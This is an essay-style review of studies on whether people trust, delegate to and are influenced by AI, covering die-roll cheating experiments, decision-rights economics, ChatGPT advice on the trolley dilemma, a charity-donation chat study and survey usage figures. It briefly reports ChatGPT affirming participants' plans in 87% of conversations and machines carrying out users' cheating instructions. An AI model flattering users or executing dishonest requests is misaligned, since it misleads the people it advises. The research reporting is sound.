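Some of this confidence in AI may have been a justification for delegating. In the second experiment, all participants rated AI's ability to make decisions like this one on a five-point scale. Among those with an AI delegate, the average was 2.81 when the decision was real and 2.63 when it was imagined. Among those with a human delegate, it was 2.47 either way. Hüholt and Szech assigned participants at random, so the groups should have started with the same opinion of AI. They infer that participants who could pass a real burden to an AI came to think better of AI because that made delegating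 easier to justify.

A study that asks about trust after people have delegated will probably overstate how well trust predicts delegation, because a person's situation can change their rating. Participants who delegated to AI rated its ability about 0.73 points higher than the other participants did. Ratings also differed by 0.18 points between the real and imagined decisions, which shows the effect of the situation. That shift is small, at 0.17 standard deviations, and cannot account for the whole 0.73 points. Biswas and colleagues avoided this bias by relating each choice to the belief that participants had reported before it.

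### Reasons to keep a decision

People with good reason to trust a machine may still prefer to do a task themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants reported the results of ten private die rolls and earned one to six cents for each, depending on the number they reported. Most could have a machine report for them. Some of these participants instructed it by writing down which number to report for each possible roll, which left almost no doubt about what it would do. Others chose example data for it to learn from, or set a dial between accuracy and profit. About half of those with this option delegated, whichever method they had.

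The people who wrote exact rules had little reason for distrust, yet about half of them reported the rolls themselves. Some may have done so because reporting ten rolls was no more work than writing six rules. But the preference appeared again in two later experiments, one using the die rolls and the other a tax return. Participants did the task themselves and also wrote instructions for a machine and for a person to do it. In both experiments, 74% said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated or asked for cheating.

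*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a similar reaction in a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which players must together contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Delegating to artificial agents made groups more successful, but most participants said afterwards that they would rather play themselves. One possible reason is that players' gains were very unequal, so a player could do badly even when the group succeeded.

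A more general explanation from economics is that people value the right to decide for its own sake. This preference is hard to measure, because someone who keeps a decision may expect to decide better. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated the preference from that expectation. They found the point at which each participant was indifferent between keeping control of a decision and delegating it to another person. They then had participants value the same possible payoffs and risks when no control was involved. Most participants valued the payoffs from delegating more highly than those from keeping control, whereas someone who cared only about money would have valued them equally. These participants had therefore been giving up money to stay in control.

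This is strong evidence against the idea that only a lack of trust prevents delegation. Suppose someone values choosing their own holiday at £20, and an AI agent would save them £15 by choosing it. They would refuse the agent even if they were sure of the saving. However, Bartling and colleagues' participants delegated to other people. People might value keeping a decision from an AI system less, for instance if they mainly dislike being under another person's control. Candrian and Scherer (2022) point out in *Rise of the machines* that delegation always involves a transfer of power and a loss of control, and that research has found people delegate too little.

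Responsibility can make people keep a decision or give it up. A doctor who must explain a treatment to the patient's family has a reason to choose it personally, however accurate the software is. But someone who expects blame may want to hand the decision over. In Hüholt and Szech's second experiment, people who delegated rated their responsibility about 0.76 points lower, on a five-point scale, than people who decided for themselves. The difference was 0.24 points larger when the delegate was AI. Other people's reactions may also encourage delegating to machines. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) found that decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people.

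Enjoyment of the work also affects whether people hand it over. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who feared a less fulfilling life wanted less automation. They also cite research in which people who published text that AI had written for them felt less ownership of it, and young professionals felt that using ChatGPT reduced their sense of accomplishment. A more reliable system would not remove such people's objection, because they would still lose the experience of doing the work.

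### Handing over without trust

People can depend heavily on a source they do not trust, so low trust in polls does not show that they are making their own decisions. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) draws on interviews with students and on think-aloud sessions in which they compared answers from AI and from human experts. The students trusted the experts more but relied more on AI, because they avoided asking experts for fear of embarrassment or looking incompetent. Interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they show how it can happen. A student may use a chatbot simply because it is easier to approach than a professor, and may not check its answers when short of time.

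Employees may also pass on AI output they doubt because their manager requires them to use AI or sets a workload that is impossible without it. A survey of how often people use AI would count them as frequent users, but their use is better evidence of their manager's trust in AI than of their own.

Some people may also delegate because a machine gives them moral cover, but in Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiments, this cover did not make delegation more common, contrary to the researchers' prediction. It did change what people asked the machine to do. About 95% of people who had no machine reported their rolls honestly, while only about 15% of those who instructed a machine by setting a dial between accuracy and profit asked for honest reports. The dial let people profit from cheating without telling the machine to lie.

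AI can also influence a decision that people believe they made themselves. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked US participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Participants first read advice for or against sacrificing the stranger, which for some included an argument. Some learned that the advice came from ChatGPT, while others believed it came from a moral adviser. The analysis covers the 1,269 people who correctly identified both their adviser and the advice.

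| Source of advice | Thought pushing was right after advice to push | Thought pushing was right after advice not to push | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral adviser, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 |

The advice changed many people's judgements, and removing the argument made no significant difference, so participants were not simply persuaded by good reasoning. They also did not need to see ChatGPT as an authority. People who followed its reasoned advice rated its moral authority at 2.79 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.19 for the moral adviser, but the two sources had statistically similar effects on judgement. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any advice that settles it and find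 reasons afterwards. This would fit their finding that people who followed the advice found it more plausible when it came from ChatGPT, although the text was the same.

Participants could not observe this influence directly, because each saw only one recommendation and could not know what they would have thought after reading the opposite one. Polls cannot detect such influence either, since people can report only the influence they are aware of.

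The experiment is a limited guide to real decisions because nobody's life depended on the answers and participants read someone else's conversation with ChatGPT. The researchers may also have overstated the effect of the advice by excluding people who could not recall it. ChatGPT gave its answers in December 2022, and Krügel and colleagues note that it later stopped taking sides in this dilemma.

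### More trust but no more influence

A newer experiment found the opposite pattern: people trusted AI more than a person, but it influenced them no more. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and had them decide in advance how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with another participant, and others had no discussion. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

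Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, but average donations were similar in the two groups. This suggests that trust did not determine how far people followed the advice.

| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
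| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. In a further analysis, the results for the two kinds of adviser were about five times as likely if there was no difference between them as if there was one. The evidence that ChatGPT's advice had no effect was weaker. The results for ChatGPT's advice and no advice were 2.4 times as likely if there was no difference between them as if there was one.

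The content of the advice may explain this. When advisers named an amount, ChatGPT and humans suggested almost the same on average, £36.70 and £35.90 respectively. ChatGPT also affirmed what the participant was doing or planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Even someone who trusts an adviser completely will not change their mind if the adviser agrees with them. When the researchers asked the same model for its own decision, without a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. If it had recommended this to participants, the difference in trust might have led to a difference in donations.

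Agreement may even have improved the ratings, since participants who saw their adviser as more agreeable also saw it as less manipulative, whether it was ChatGPT or a person. A high trust rating could therefore mean that the adviser had supported what the participant already wanted to do. The human advisers were also easy to outdo, since they were strangers with no special knowledge who wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 for ChatGPT. More than a third of the people they advised did not believe they were talking to a human, although excluding these participants did not change the main results.

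Participants in the study by Maier and colleagues always made the final decision, so the study measured influence rather than delegation. Even so, its results and those of Krügel and colleagues both suggest that polls asking people to rate an adviser do not show how far its advice will change what they do. That also depends on what the adviser recommends and how much people want someone to settle the question.

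### What usage figures count as delegation

Some analysts look at what people report doing with AI rather than whether they say they trust it. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), for example, reports that 16% of the 18,152 people surveyed in 23 markets had used AI that acts on their behalf, without human intervention, in the previous six months. EY concluded that people choose to use AI in everyday life even though they say they do not trust it.

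The 16% seems to cover very different activities. According to EY, 11% of respondents let AI refill shopping carts and make purchases automatically, 11% let it manage their finances and banking tasks, 10% used agents to buy products, and 9% had used a self-driving vehicle or taxi. These shares add up to 41%, so if the 16% are the people who had done at least one of these things, they had each done between two and three on average.

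Respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as AI, so some may have counted services that follow fixed rules, such as a regular cat food delivery that refills a cart automatically or a bank's savings app that moves money by a set rule. In the Consumer Reports survey, only 1% of American respondents reported using a financial service in which AI acted without fixed rules. The large gap between that and 11% is a reason for caution, even though the two surveys asked different questions in different countries. A passenger in a self-driving taxi also hasn't delegated in the same way as a shopper with an agent, because the passenger chose the destination and the company chose the software.

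The 16% is an average that gives each market equal weight, so Singapore counted as much as India. EY reports that 24% of people in its "Pioneer Markets" had used autonomous AI, compared with 11% in lagging markets. But EY chose the pioneers partly by how many people used autonomous AI and how positive they felt about AI, so the comparison cannot show that positive feelings lead people to delegate.

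A stricter definition of delegation would exclude some of these activities and include others that EY did not ask about. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) defines it as adopting an AI system's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or less thought of one's own. By this definition, a man who asks a chatbot about chest pain and stays at home because of its answer has delegated, although the chatbot took no action. A woman whose AI agent buys her usual washing powder has not delegated, because the purchase is not consequential. Strictly, most participants in the incentivised experiments did not delegate either, because their decisions were worth only pennies.

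Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno conclude that the existing evidence does not establish widespread delegation in this sense. Most of the studies they cite on health, law, finance and personal guidance examine intentions, willingness, adoption or self-reported use, and do not observe people relying on AI in consequential decisions. They argue for a research programme and do not count studies systematically, but the surveys of trust and willingness to delegate also lack observations of such reliance.

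Records from AI agents come closer to observing behaviour. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis, which found that the share of interactions in which users delegated a task to the company's coding agent rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August 2025. The analysis covers only programming and does not show how closely users supervised the work. Some users of AI agents describe "babysitting" them, meaning that they hand over the work but check most of what the agent does. Anthropic's definition of delegation includes this, but Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's does not.

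To distinguish these users from those who let an agent decide, researchers would need to know how often people approve its actions without reading them. A log of approvals would also have to show whether the user opened each draft and for how long, because otherwise someone who studies a draft contract before clicking "approve" leaves the same entry as someone who never opens it. Even that would not prove that the user was in control, because people may read a proposed action and miss what is wrong with it. When Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users descriptions of ways agents fail, the failures they considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.
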